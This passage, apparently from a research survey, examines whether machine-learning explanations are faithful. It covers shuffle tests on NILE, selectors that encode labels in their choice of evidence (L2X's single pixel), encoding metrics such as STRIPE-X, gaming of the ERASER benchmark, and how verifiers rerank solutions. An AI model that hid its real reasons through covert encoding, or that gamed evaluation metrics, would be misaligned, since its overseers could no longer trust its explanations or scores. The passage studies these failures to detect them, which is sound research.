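A classifier that read the two original sentences directly got 91.5% right, and NILE got about 91% when its processor received both the sentences and the explanations. Limiting the processor to explanations lowered accuracy much more on text from sources outside the system's training data, where the explanation-only versions got between 55% and 62% right, compared with 79% for the direct classifier.

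In the explanation-only version, the two sentences can affect the label only through the writers' three explanations. The processor's decision must therefore depend on those explanations, though perhaps not on what a human reader would see as their argument.

Kumar and Talukdar also built a system whose explanations could not affect its labels. The direct classifier chose a label, and the system returned the explanation produced by the writer for that label. On 100 test pairs, human judges rated an average of 81.4 of its explanations correct, compared with 82.4 and 81.4 for the two main versions of NILE. A reader could not have told from the explanations which system had used them to choose labels.

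### The shuffle test

When the processor can see the original sentences, it might make little use of the explanations' content. If it scores each explanation separately, it has to use them to some extent, because otherwise all three labels would get the same score. But it could use an explanation only to identify the label. Human explanations differ in form from label to label, so the processor could recognise an entailment explanation by its wording, then work out from the two sentences alone whether entailment holds, without using the reason given in the explanation.

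Kumar and Talukdar tried to prevent this by training the processor on negative examples. For a pair labelled entailment, they also gave the processor entailment explanations from other pairs and trained it to score the right explanation higher. They compared versions trained with and without these examples.

In one test, the researchers deleted the explanations. In another, the shuffle test, they replaced each explanation with a random one for the same label, so the pair about the truck might come with an entailment explanation about a dog in a park. The results below are for the versions that score each explanation separately.

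| Training | Normal accuracy | Explanations deleted | Explanations shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without negative examples | 91.6% | 33.8% | 88.1% |
| With negative examples | 91.3% | 33.8% | 35.3% |

Deleting the explanations reduced both versions to about the level of guessing among three labels, so this test would suggest that both depend on their explanations. The shuffle test shows that the version without negative examples needed an explanation of each kind, but which one it received made little difference. It could have labelled the truck pair "entailment" and offered the sentence about leaning, even though a sentence about a dog would probably have led to the same label. That version's explanations are therefore very poor evidence of why it chose its answers.

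For the version with negative examples, the decision depended on whether the explanation fitted the pair. This rules out the use of explanations purely as tags, but it doesn't show that the processor followed the reasons in them. The random explanations were mostly about other subjects, so a processor could learn to reject any explanation about the wrong subject and use the rest as tags. Given three explanations about the truck, it would reject none and choose the label from the original sentences. Given three shuffled explanations, it would reject them all and guess. This processor would also score about 91% normally and fall to about a third in the shuffle test. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that the system may have learned other shortcuts, and that it passed the test because they had designed its training to prevent it from using explanations purely as tags.

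A stricter test would keep an explanation's subject and style and change only what it argues for. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes such a test for language models that answer multiple-choice questions. A model rewrites an explanation to support a different option while keeping its style and structure, and a model then answers the question from the rewritten text. However, the answering model is told to choose the best answer "based on the explanation". A changed answer would therefore show that a model can follow such an explanation when told to, but it might not have done so when it first answered.

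### Should the writer know the label?

A system that argues for every label has to argue for some false ones. In *LIREx*, Zhao and Vydiswaran (2020) considered this a flaw. In one of their examples, the premise is "Families waiting in line at an amusement park for their turn to ride" and the hypothesis is "People are waiting to see a movie". The correct label is contradiction, but NILE's entailment generator produced "People are waiting to see a movie at an amusement park". They argue that supplying the label forces a generator to make such things up.

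LIREx gives the label only to a network that highlights words in the hypothesis. The explanation generator receives the two sentences and the highlighted words. For the amusement-park pair, with entailment as the label, it produced "People waiting in line are not waiting to see a movie". This is a reasonable explanation of the pair, but it supports contradiction.

LIREx then chooses one of its three explanations. An ordinary classifier predicts a label using only the two sentences, and the system selects the explanation generated for that label. A final network uses the sentences and that explanation to produce the answer. The system therefore has a provisional label before any part of it has evaluated an explanation. Accuracy was 91.87%, only slightly above the 91.55% of a similar network that used no explanations.

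Zhao and Vydiswaran also tested having the system pick one of a pair's three explanations at random. Accuracy fell only from 91.80% to 91.55%. When they put NILE's explanations into the same system, accuracy fell from 91.46% to 85.58%. They took this as a sign that LIREx's explanations are more reliable, since even a random one tends to be sensible. But it also means the choice of explanation hardly affected the answer. The test was milder than NILE's shuffle, because the random explanation still belonged to the right pair and might have agreed with the other two.

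*Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* takes the opposite view, that an explanation should depend strongly on the label. Its method, masked label regularization, penalizes the model when it can write an explanation without relying on the label. The researchers gave the trained system every possible label for each test question and counted how often it wrote a different explanation for each one. Averaged across three datasets, it did so 78.4% of the time without the regularization and 88.7% with it. The largest gain, from 54.8% to 74.7%, was on a task of deciding which of two statements makes sense. The measure is easy to satisfy, since two explanations count as different even if they give the same reason in slightly different words.

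The researchers accept that their system will produce bad reasoning for wrong labels, and consider this desirable because users need to know why the system made its prediction. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer often has to include a mistake. If a system answered "entailment" for the amusement-park pair, "People waiting in line are not waiting to see a movie" would be true but could hardly be the reason. But NILE's writer would have produced its false sentence about a movie at an amusement park whatever answer the system later gave, so the sentence is no evidence that the system made that mistake. Zhao and Vydiswaran are right that a writer can produce such a sentence just because it was given that label to justify.

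Hiding the label creates another difficulty for a system that compares cases. If the writer produces an argument for contradiction whichever label the system requests, the processor has nothing to compare, and Kumar and Talukdar's objection to ExplainThenPredict also applies. A writer that produces the best case it can for each label leaves more of the decision to the processor, which can detect, for example, that the case for entailment relies on a false statement.

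### Competing cases in newer systems

*Explainable Fake News Detection With Large Language Model* (2024) describes *L-Defense*, a system that has a language model justify both "true" and "false" for each news claim. It assumes that the correct side can make a sounder and more informative case. In the paper's own check, the "false" justifications got better ratings when the claim was false and the "true" ones when it was true, while the two were rated about equally for half-true claims. This difference makes comparing the two cases useful for finding the right answer.

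Other systems collect evidence for each candidate but don't restrict the final model to that evidence. *Quantum-Inspired Trace-Augmented Evidence Selection for Reasoning over Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) groups pieces of evidence by the option they support, then prompts a strong language model to identify the option with the most support. The model also receives the question and the options, and could often answer from those alone.

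*HYPER* (2026) resembles the introspective generator. It forms a provisional answer to a multiple-choice question, works out what evidence should exist if that answer is right, and searches a collection of documents for it. One of its three search queries looks for passages that directly support the provisional answer. Because the passages come from existing documents, the system can't invent supporting passages, and a failed search could count against the answer. But the provisional answer still affects what the final model reads, and the retrieved passages don't explain how the system arrived at that answer.

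Some systems take the final choice away from the language model. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, had a model write arguments about a claim and used a formal rule to reach the verdict. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, extended this to a choice among nine treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. In their system, ArgEval, a model uses clinical guidelines to write arguments for and against each treatment, and gives each argument conditions for when it applies and a strength between 0 and 1. For each patient, the model extracts facts such as age from the case description, and the system drops the arguments that don't apply. A fixed formula then turns the strengths of the remaining arguments into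 a score for each treatment.

Suppose a treatment starts at 0.5 and has two supporting arguments, with strengths 0.6 and 0.5, and one opposing argument with strength 0.3. The formula combines the supporting arguments into

$$1 - (1 - 0.6)(1 - 0.5) = 0.8$$

Support exceeds opposition by 0.5, so the score moves halfway from 0.5 to 1, which gives 0.75. If the model had given the opposing argument a strength of 0.9, opposition would exceed support by 0.1. The score would then move a tenth of the way from 0.5 to 0, which gives 0.45, and the system would no longer favour the treatment.

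Dejl and colleagues call these explanations faithful by construction, which is true of the calculation. A doctor can see every argument that contributed to a score, change a strength and see exactly how the result changes. The system also writes its arguments before it receives any patient's details, so it can't adjust them to suit a decision it has already made about that patient. But it gets the strengths by prompting the language model for a number. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, found that this simple approach beat considerably more complex ways of scoring arguments. In the example, the recommendation depends on whether the opposing argument gets 0.3 or 0.9, but the explanation doesn't give the model's reason for choosing one number over the other.

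ArgEval's accuracy also depended heavily on its design. With one language model, its scores agreed with labels based on an oncologist's rules between 63% and 88% of the time, depending on the version. Asking the same model directly gave 86% agreement. With another model, ArgEval's agreement ranged from 44% to 85%, and asking directly gave 88%.

### Testing the choice between candidates

Ordinary language models also give reasons for choosing between candidates, although nothing in their design forces the choice to depend on those reasons. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested whether it does by supplying the information the model had cited as missing. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B was asked which film's director died later, using short profiles of six films. It rejected *The Hole in the Wall*, giving as its reason that the profile didn't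 mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence with a year of death, taken from another film's profile, and the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. An irrelevant sentence of similar length didn't change its answer.

The overall results were less clear. Rastogi ran the experiment in three parts, with six models in total. In the first part, questions on which only the missing fact switched the model to the rejected candidate outnumbered those on which only the irrelevant sentence did by about 3.6 to 1. The other two parts showed no statistically reliable difference at the rejected candidate. The strongest result concerned only the irrelevant sentence. With six options, it changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate than when he added it to a candidate the model hadn't mentioned. Some of the switches may therefore have happened because the edit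 drew attention to a candidate the model was already considering, not because it answered the complaint.

A choice can also depend on how well someone presents a case. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which four language models wrote 1,200 arguments for either side in 15 legal disputes, and another model acted as judge. An argument might change the decision by raising a point the judge would have missed, or by presenting a familiar point more persuasively. To distinguish these effects, the researchers gave the advocates a summary of the points made in the real case for some arguments but not for others.

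When a system writes a case for every candidate answer, researchers can test how it chooses among them. They can shuffle the cases, rewrite them or give one side a better writer, and see whether the decision changes. These experiments don't explain why each case was written as it was. Suppose NILE's contradiction writer has learned to write confidently whenever the hypothesis contains the word "sleeping", because that word was common in contradictions during training. The explanation-only processor might then choose contradiction because that case reads best. It would pass a test of whether its decision depends on the explanations, and the user would see a sensible sentence about why a man can't be asleep while he rides a bicycle. But the explanation wouldn't show that the word "sleeping" had influenced the decision by making the writer more confident.

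## How can the answer leak through the evidence?

Suppose a bank uses one program to pick five lines from an applicant's file and another to decide on the loan from those lines alone. The first program has access to the whole file. If it associates the applicant's postcode with unpaid loans, it can signal "refuse" by picking odd-numbered lines, just as it would signal "grant" by picking even-numbered ones. The second program can then refuse the loan without using the content of any line, and the applicant receives five true facts that had nothing to do with the refusal. This is encoding, in which the system conveys the answer through its choice of evidence rather than the evidence's content.

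### A digit from a single pixel

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found an extreme case of encoding in L2X, a method that trains a selector and a predictor together, like the generator and predictor in Lei and colleagues' system. The selector could show the predictor only one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, yet the predictor named the right digit 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw all 784 pixels.

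The brightness of one pixel reveals very little about which of ten digits is in the image. But the selector has 784 pixels to choose from and needs only ten to encode the digit. It can recognise a 3 from the whole image and show a pixel that the predictor has learned to treat as "3", then show a different pixel for a 7. The researchers gave the same single pixels to a network that had not trained with the selector and so could not have learned its code. That network got 11.4% right, about the same as guessing.

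Jethani and colleagues also proved that this kind of training rewards encoding. Suppose that the input fully determines the label, that the input has at least as many features (such as pixels or words) as there are possible labels, and that training penalises the selector for each feature it shows. The best solution then shows at most one feature of any input. The selector does all the classifying and encodes the label in its choice of feature, and it can also encode a label by showing nothing. The penalty is meant to keep explanations short enough to read, but it also makes a code score better in training than a fuller account of the evidence.

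The proof also applies when the input leaves the label uncertain, because different selections can stand for different probabilities. There are more than 75 million ways to pick five words from a 100-word review, so the choice of words can very precisely convey the probability that the review is positive.

Sometimes the selected evidence is relevant, but the explanation omits the feature that made it relevant. Doctors measure troponin, a protein in the blood, to check for heart injury. For a patient with chest pain, the best guide to the risk of death may be a heart scan if troponin is abnormal and a chest X-ray if it is normal. A selector can show the predictor whichever image matters without the troponin result, and the predictor can infer that result from which image it gets. A doctor who reads the explanation sees a relevant image but doesn't learn that the blood test mattered. Jethani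 and colleagues call troponin a control flow feature because it determines which other features matter, and they proved that joint training favours leaving such features out.

### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers both the pixel code and the missing blood test. Let $Y$ be the label, $v$ the set of features that the selector shows and $x_v$ their values. Let $E_v$ be 1 if the selector chose exactly that set and 0 otherwise. The explanations are encoding if, for some that the selector actually produces,

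$$P(Y \mid x_v, E_v = 1) \neq P(Y \mid x_v)$$

Someone who already knows the values could still guess the label better after learning that the selector chose to show those values.

Their main example uses three fair coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each recorded as 0 or 1. If $c = 1$, the label copies $a$ with 90% probability and is otherwise the opposite of $a$. If $c = 0$, it copies $b$ in the same way. The explanation shows $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$, and never shows $c$.

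Suppose the explanation shows that $a$ is 1. Anyone who knows how the selector works can infer that $c = 1$, so the label is 1 with 90% probability. Someone who knows only that $a$ is 1 has to allow for both values of $c$. Half the time the label copies $a$, and half the time it copies $b$, which $a$ does nothing to predict:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid a = 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5) = 0.7$$

The gap between 70% and 90% comes from the hidden coin $c$. If the explanation showed both $c$ and the coin that the label copies, it would no longer be encoding, because its values alone would give 90%. The selection can also vary without revealing anything about the label, as it would if the selector tossed a fourth, unrelated coin to decide between $a$ and $b$.

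Puli and colleagues describe explanations without encoding as "what you see is what you get", since all of their information about the label is in the values they show. But the system may not have used those values. An explanation that always shows the same features can never be encoding, because the choice of features never varies. A bank could show every applicant their income and pass this test, even if its program decided entirely by postcode.

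The definition can apply to the correct labels in a dataset or to the labels a particular model gives, and Puli and colleagues note that researchers often blend the two. A refused applicant needs an explanation of the model's label, whether or not it was correct.

### Correlations that selection creates

A selector and predictor can develop a code without anyone designing one. Suppose 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain both a full stop and a comma. Early in training, the selector happens to pick the full stop from 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones, and the comma from the rest. The predictor receives only these selections, so it learns that a full stop makes a positive label somewhat more likely. The selector then does better by picking full stops from positive reviews, which strengthens the pattern and makes the predictor rely on it more. Eventually a selected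 full stop may predict the label perfectly, even though every review contains one.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that earlier researchers had overlooked this effect of the selector. The selected words and their labels reflect how words and labels go together after one particular selector has made its choices, but those researchers had treated them as a sample of how words and labels go together in the reviews. In an example that Liu and colleagues chose as an illustration, a system's entire explanation for judging a beer's appearance positively was a full stop.

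To test how easily a predictor learns from uninformative text, Liu and colleagues had a selector pick a random tenth of each review, with no reward for picking useful words. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on its training reviews. Another predictor, trained on full reviews, got only about 58% right on the same fragments. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fragments contained little information about the reviewer's opinion, and that the first predictor reached 95% by learning trivial patterns.

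The 58% may understate how informative the fragments were, because the network was trained on full reviews and wasn't trained on fragments. The 95% also didn't hold on new reviews, so the predictor may largely have memorised its training examples. The experiment shows that high training accuracy is poor evidence that the selected words support the label, but it doesn't isolate the feedback between selector and predictor.

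A more direct test uses a third network, the attacker, which picks words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats full stops as positive, the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review and the predictor will call the review positive. Attacks on the standard design succeeded very often. Liu and colleagues then trained the predictor to give both labels a 50% probability whenever it received the attacker's picks, so that it would stop relying on such patterns. After this training, attacks succeeded about half the time, roughly the rate expected from random guessing.

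The attacker might also pick real evidence, such as a few words of praise from a mostly negative review, and the correction would train the predictor to ignore praise. Liu and colleagues argue that this does limited harm. Suppose the predictor sees praise equally often from positive reviews, where its target is 100% positive, and from the attacker, where its target is 50%. Its prediction will settle at 75%, and should be higher if praise is more common in positive reviews. In all nine comparisons on beer reviews, the correction also brought the selected words closer to those that people had highlighted, which makes the explanations more plausible but not necessarily more faithful.

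The way a system hides features can also create a code. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate on cold days, and on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea on warm days. Temperature matters every day because it determines which sales count. Many systems hide a feature by setting it to zero. If a selector hid the temperature only on warm days, the predictor would learn that zero means "warm". The explanations for warm days would then leave out the temperature even though the predictor relied on it.

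Ellinson and colleagues' system replaces each hidden value with a random draw from that feature's values in the data, so a hidden temperature looks like any other. It draws each feature separately, so a predictor could in principle detect unlikely combinations, such as a freezing day with record sales of iced tea. They found no sign of this kind of leak in their experiments.

### Tests for encoding

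Several tests score an explanation by how well some part of the input predicts the label. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", covers the selected features and trains a new model on the rest. If the new model does badly, the explanation gets a high score, because it seems to have captured everything useful. According to Puli and colleagues, another test, FRESH, does much the same but deletes the selected features instead of covering them.

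Both tests give the coin explanation the best possible score. When $c = 1$, the explanation shows $a$ and leaves out $b$ and $c$. The label copies $a$, so $b$ doesn't help predict it, and $c$ is useless without the coin it points to. The new model can only guess the label from $b$ and $c$, so the tests don't detect that the explanation omitted $c$. The complement predictor that Yu and colleagues added to their introspective generator also works from what the explanation leaves out, and would miss $c$ for the same reason.

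Jethani and colleagues' EVAL-X instead scores the selected features with a separate model, trained on inputs with each feature hidden at random half the time. This model learns what any set of values implies about the label, but it can't learn a code, because chance alone determined which features it saw. The 11.4% accuracy on L2X's single pixels came from a model of this kind. Jethani and colleagues also built REAL-X, which trains its predictor in the same way and then trains a selector to work with it. On the digits, REAL-X had an accuracy of 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X, so its selected pixels contained much more real evidence than L2X's.

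In the version that Puli and colleagues analyse, the EVAL-X score is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual label. A score of 0 would mean that the model was always certain and right, while −0.69 is the score for giving each of two labels 50%. For the coin explanation, the model sees one coin and gives 70% to the label that matches it. That label is correct 90% of the time, so the score is

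$$0.9 \ln 0.7 + 0.1 \ln 0.3 \approx -0.44$$

Showing $c$ along with the relevant coin would score −0.33, the highest possible here. Puli and colleagues proved that an encoding explanation can never reach the highest possible EVAL-X score, a property they call weak detection. But it can score higher than non-encoding explanations. Always showing $a$ scores −0.61 and always showing $c$ scores −0.69, so the encoding explanation scores highest if the selector may show only one coin.

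This also affects REAL-X. In Jethani and colleagues' simulations, where REAL-X could show several features, it included the control flow feature every time, while the jointly trained methods included it 24% to 62% of the time. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one feature, it left out the control flow feature and produced encoding explanations. Ellinson and colleagues describe REAL-X as free of leakage, which is fair in that its predictor can't learn a code. But the selector can still use a feature to make its choice and then leave that feature out to keep the explanation short.

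Puli and colleagues therefore proposed STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\phi$$

Here $\phi$ is the average information that the choice of features gives about the label once the values of those features are known. It is zero only if there is no encoding. The weight $\alpha$, which they set to 20, determines how much encoding lowers the score. For the coin explanation, $\phi$ is about 0.10, which lowers the score from −0.44 to about −2.5. With a large enough weight, every encoding explanation scores below every non-encoding one, a property they call strong detection. If there are two equally common labels, a score below −0.69 indicates encoding.

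They compared the tests on images made of four patches, two containing a colour and two containing a cat or dog. The colour determined whether the label depended on the top or bottom animal. Higher scores are better on all three tests.

| Patches shown | Encoding? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and relevant animal | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
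| Top or bottom colour, as a code for the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Whichever patch best predicts the likely label | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Relevant animal without the colour | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR gave two of the encoding explanations the same score as the best explanation. EVAL-X ranked those two below the best explanation but above always showing the bottom animal. Only STRIPE-X put all three encoding explanations at the bottom. But in practice, researchers have to estimate both parts of STRIPE-X with trained models, and errors in those models can produce misleading scores. Puli and colleagues construct a case in which a badly trained EVAL-X model gives a perfect score to an explanation that shows only random noise.

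### Evidence chosen to suit a label

A system can also get a good score by picking words that typically go with its answer. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, took the label a classifier had given a film review and picked the words in the review most typical of that label in the training data. EVAL-X recovered the correct label 83.7% of the time from ten such words and 92.4% of the time from 100, almost matching the classifier's own accuracy of 92.5%. Hsia and colleagues also found that someone with access to EVAL-X could search a review for any single word that made EVAL-X give the desired label.

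These results don't contradict the proof that EVAL-X weakly detects encoding. Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy and a related ranking score, as Jethani and colleagues had proposed, whereas the proof is about log probabilities. In the coin example, EVAL-X gives the correct label the higher probability 90% of the time, which is as accurate as any explanation allows. Its only mistake is being 70% confident when it should be 90% confident, which doesn't affect its accuracy. When Puli and colleagues measured accuracy in their own experiments, they confirmed that several encoding explanations tied for the best score.

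A word like "superb" is evidence of a positive review, so EVAL-X is right to predict "positive" from it. But Hsia and colleagues picked their words using only the review and the classifier's label, so, like the bank's letter writers, they had no information about how the classifier had reached its decision.

Hsia and colleagues gamed two scores from another benchmark, ERASER, without changing any explanations. One score is higher if the model stays confident when it sees only the highlighted words, and the other is higher if it loses confidence when those words are missing. Because cut-up reviews look different from full ones, the researchers could add a program that recognised the cut-up reviews and reported whatever confidence would raise the scores. The original model still handled full reviews. For film reviews, the combined score for randomly highlighted words rose from −0.05 to 0.77.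 The best ordinary highlighting method they tested scored 0.37.

Common highlighting methods such as SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM can also select evidence to suit an answer, because they score each part of an input by its effect on one chosen label. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) describes a patient who has a 55% chance of returning to hospital according to the full discharge notes, which include the phrase "denies chest pain". If the highlights leave out "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%.

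If the method uses the true label to choose its highlights, they can predict that label better than the full notes do. The highlights contain only part of the notes, so the improvement must come from the label. If the method uses the model's predicted label instead, the highlights can't outperform the full notes on average, but they can make the prediction look too certain for particular patients. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath suggest choosing highlights that keep the probabilities of all the labels close to those implied by the full notes. For a patient with a 52% risk of dying, such highlights would include evidence for both death and survival. This makes them a better summary of the notes, but it doesn't show which words the model used.

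### Evidence that a language model selects or writes

Puli and colleagues used STRIPE-X to test Llama 3, a general language model, on invented reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow". Each review ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives, so the ending determined which adjective described the film, much as $c$ determined which coin mattered. The model had to say whether the review of the film was positive or negative and select the words it based its answer on.

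The model's explanations scored −2.78, well below the −0.69 threshold. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that described the film but left out the ending. When the ending of the review about the hollow film changed, the model selected "resplendent" instead of "hollow", so the ending had affected its choice. The prompt told the model to include all the words it had looked at but also asked for "as few words as possible", so the model may have left out the ending to be brief. Either way, a reader who saw only "resplendent" would not know that the ending mattered.

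When a system writes its explanation, the wording can reveal the answer, just as a pixel's position can. If a bank's letters use "unfortunately" only when the explanation supports refusal, a program that reads them can refuse the loan based on that word and ignore the reason that follows. NILE's shuffle test showed a similar weakness in one version, which did nearly as well with explanations of the right kind taken from other sentence pairs.

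Some measures of explanation quality directly reward giving away the answer. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested a measure of how much an explanation improves another model's accuracy. On a set of true-or-false questions, facts collected by people improved accuracy by 13.8 percentage points, while a sentence that only stated the answer improved it by 40.6. Leakage-adjusted simulatability, a measure designed to reduce this problem, couldn't produce a score when every explanation gave away its answer.

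RORA begins by training a small model to predict the answer from the explanation alone, on the assumption that it will rely on obvious cues instead of reasoning. Another model then rewrites the words that the small model relied on most, making one version to suit each possible answer. The final evaluator trains on all these versions with the correct answer unchanged, so it has to learn to ignore the rewritten words. It scored the human-written facts at 0.115, the same facts with the answer added at 0.119, and the bare answer at only 0.038. This is a large improvement, but a cue that the small model misses could still leak the answer.

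Chess moves are easier to remove from an explanation because they have a standard notation. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini choose moves in endgame puzzles and explain them, then asked two other models to work out each move from the position and the explanation. They succeeded 68% and 74% of the time with the full explanations, 7% and 2% with the moves and other direct hints masked, and 5% and 1% with the position alone, so almost all of the help came from the explanation naming the move or hinting at it directly.

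In a larger set of puzzles, GPT-4.1-mini itself recovered 38% to 40% of its own moves from masked explanations. The remaining wording may have contained hints that only the same model could use, or the model may have chosen the same move again from the position.

Puli and colleagues leave open the problem of how to test for encoding in free text. With highlighted words, researchers can compare how well the words predict the label when a selector chose them and when they were picked at random. Researchers can't make this comparison for a sentence written to support an answer, because they can't separate its content from the writer's decision to include it.

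## What does a verifier's choice explain?

A system can also collect several explanations without asking for any of them to suit a particular answer. In reranking, as with the eight solutions to the truck example, a verifier scores finished solutions and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The user reads only that solution, which doesn't include the reason it was chosen.

### Sampling, scoring and returning

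Cobbe and colleagues used reranking on mathematics word problems in 2021, and later systems follow much the same steps. Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, set them out for a typical system. To train the verifier, researchers have a language model write many solutions to questions with known answers. They label a solution 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the verifier learns to predict this label from the question and the whole solution. For a new question $q$, the model writes solutions $s_1, \dots, s_N$, the verifier $M$ estimates how likely each is to be correct, and the system returns the one with the highest estimate:

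$$s^* = \arg\max_{s_i} M(s_i \mid q)$$

An outcome verifier reads the reasoning, but its training labels depend only on the final answer. A step verifier, also called a process reward model, scores each step given the question and the steps before it. The system then combines the step scores, for example by taking the lowest. Other verifiers ignore the reasoning and score only the answer.

### Two decisions behind one solution

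Suppose someone has 5 loose apples and 3 bags of 4 apples, and asks a model how many apples that makes. The model writes four solutions, and an outcome verifier gives them these made-up scores:

| Solution | Reasoning | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 4 = 12, and 12 + 5 = 17 | 17 | 0.81 |
| B | 5 + 3 = 8, and 8 × 4 = 32 | 32 | 0.35 |
| C | 5 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 17 | 17 | 0.92 |
| D | 5 × 4 = 20, and 20 − 3 = 17 | 17 | 0.64 |

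The system returns C after two decisions. The model arrived at 17 while writing C, and the verifier scored C above the other three. The text of C may correctly describe how the model arrived at 17, but it can't explain why the verifier preferred C to A. The verifier may favour short solutions, or C may resemble solutions that had right answers in training, and the text would be the same either way. If the verifier had given B a score of 0.95, the user would have received B and its answer of 32, even though the text of C would have been the same.

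Someone with all the solutions and scores for many questions might notice that the system nearly always returns the shortest solution, but a user who sees only one returned solution can't.

Reranking can also make a good-looking solution weaker evidence that its answer is right. Suppose that 60% of solutions with right answers contain no visible mistake, compared with 10% of those with wrong answers. For a single solution, the absence of visible mistakes has a likelihood ratio of 6. Now suppose the model writes eight solutions, which are either all right or all wrong, and the verifier picks one without a visible mistake whenever it can. If mistakes occur independently across solutions, it will find one 99.9% of the time when the answers are right and $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%, of the time when they are wrong. The ratio falls to about 1.75 because the system, like Yudkowsky's clever arguer, has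 searched for something that looks good.

### Keeping a record of the choice

A system can explain its choice in a separate record. *FINEVERIFY* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a verifier for questions that require searching the web. A language model splits the question into requirements, looks for evidence on whether a candidate answer meets each one, and marks each requirement as supported, contradicted or not found. The candidate's score is the share of requirements marked as supported. With four candidates per question, the verifier raised GPT-5-mini's average accuracy from 59.2% to 67.4%.

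If one candidate meets five of six requirements and the others meet four, the record shows exactly why the system returned the first. Readers can check this calculation, as they can with the treatment scores in ArgEval, but a language model judges whether each candidate meets each requirement. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 266 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 256.

The record is less helpful when candidates tie. One test question asked which team an esports player had previously been on, and both Jin Air Green Wings and Ever8 Winners met every requirement. Because the system normally stops once a candidate meets them all, it would return whichever team it found first, and a list of satisfied requirements wouldn't reveal that. The record also doesn't describe the search that led to the answer, since the verifier doesn't need it.

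### Working backward from the answer

In mathematics, a verifier can test an answer by putting it back into the question. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, add the candidate answer to the question as a known fact, hide one of the original numbers, and ask the model to recover it. In the apple problem, the new question is how many bags of 4 apples, plus 5 loose apples, make 17. The equation $5 + 4x = 17$ gives 3, which matches the hidden number. With the candidate 32, the equation $5 + 4x = 32$ gives 6.75 bags.

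Weng and colleagues hide each number in turn, because some numbers have no effect on the answer. In one of their examples, the problem gives the hours that Dana worked on Friday, Saturday and Sunday, and the question is how much she earned at the weekend. Friday's hours can't be recovered from the right answer. The model attempts each backward question several times, and the system selects the candidate answer for which the model's results most often match the hidden numbers. With one early model, this raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 60.8% to 65.1%. When the system already chose its answer by a majority vote over many solutions, accuracy rose only from 78.0% to 78.3%.

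Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, combine the two methods by multiplying each answer's share of the votes by its share of the backward matches and taking the square root. In one example, the model had to find the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. Of 40 solutions, 24 gave the middle number, 23, and 16 gave the correct answer, 21. The researchers then hid the 69 and had the model work back to it from each answer. Starting from 21, the model recovered 69 in all ten attempts, while starting from 23 it got 75 every time. The combined score therefore favoured 21, despite its fewer votes.

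A match is good evidence that an answer fits, because a wrong total would rarely lead back to the right number of bags. But an answer can fit and still be incomplete. If a question asks for every number whose square is 9, the candidate "3" leads back to 9 but leaves out −3.

The check is no evidence of how the model found the answer. Solutions A, C and D all end in 17, and the check uses only the question and that 17, so it can't distinguish between them. Solution D subtracts 3 bags from 20 apples, which makes no sense, but it passes just as A does. If the system chooses answers by this check, the recovered numbers explain why it returned 17 instead of 32, but not why it displayed one solution ending in 17 rather than another.

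### Right answers with invalid reasoning

Solutions like D were very common in Kawabata and Sugawara's experiments with Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023. They used yes-or-no questions, which a model can often get right by luck, and each question required combining several facts. The model's answer was correct in 59% of solutions, but GPT-4, which had the relevant facts for each question, judged the reasoning valid in only 19% of those, or about 11% of all solutions. The 19% is approximate because GPT-4's judgements agreed only moderately well with the researchers' own on a sample of 100.

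A verifier trained on final answers learns to treat all 59 of those solutions as good examples. To test how this affects its choices, Kawabata and Sugawara gave verifiers sets of five solutions: one with a correct answer and valid reasoning, two with a correct answer and invalid reasoning, and two with a wrong answer. A verifier trained in the usual way picked the valid solution 30.1% of the time, compared with 20% expected from random choice.

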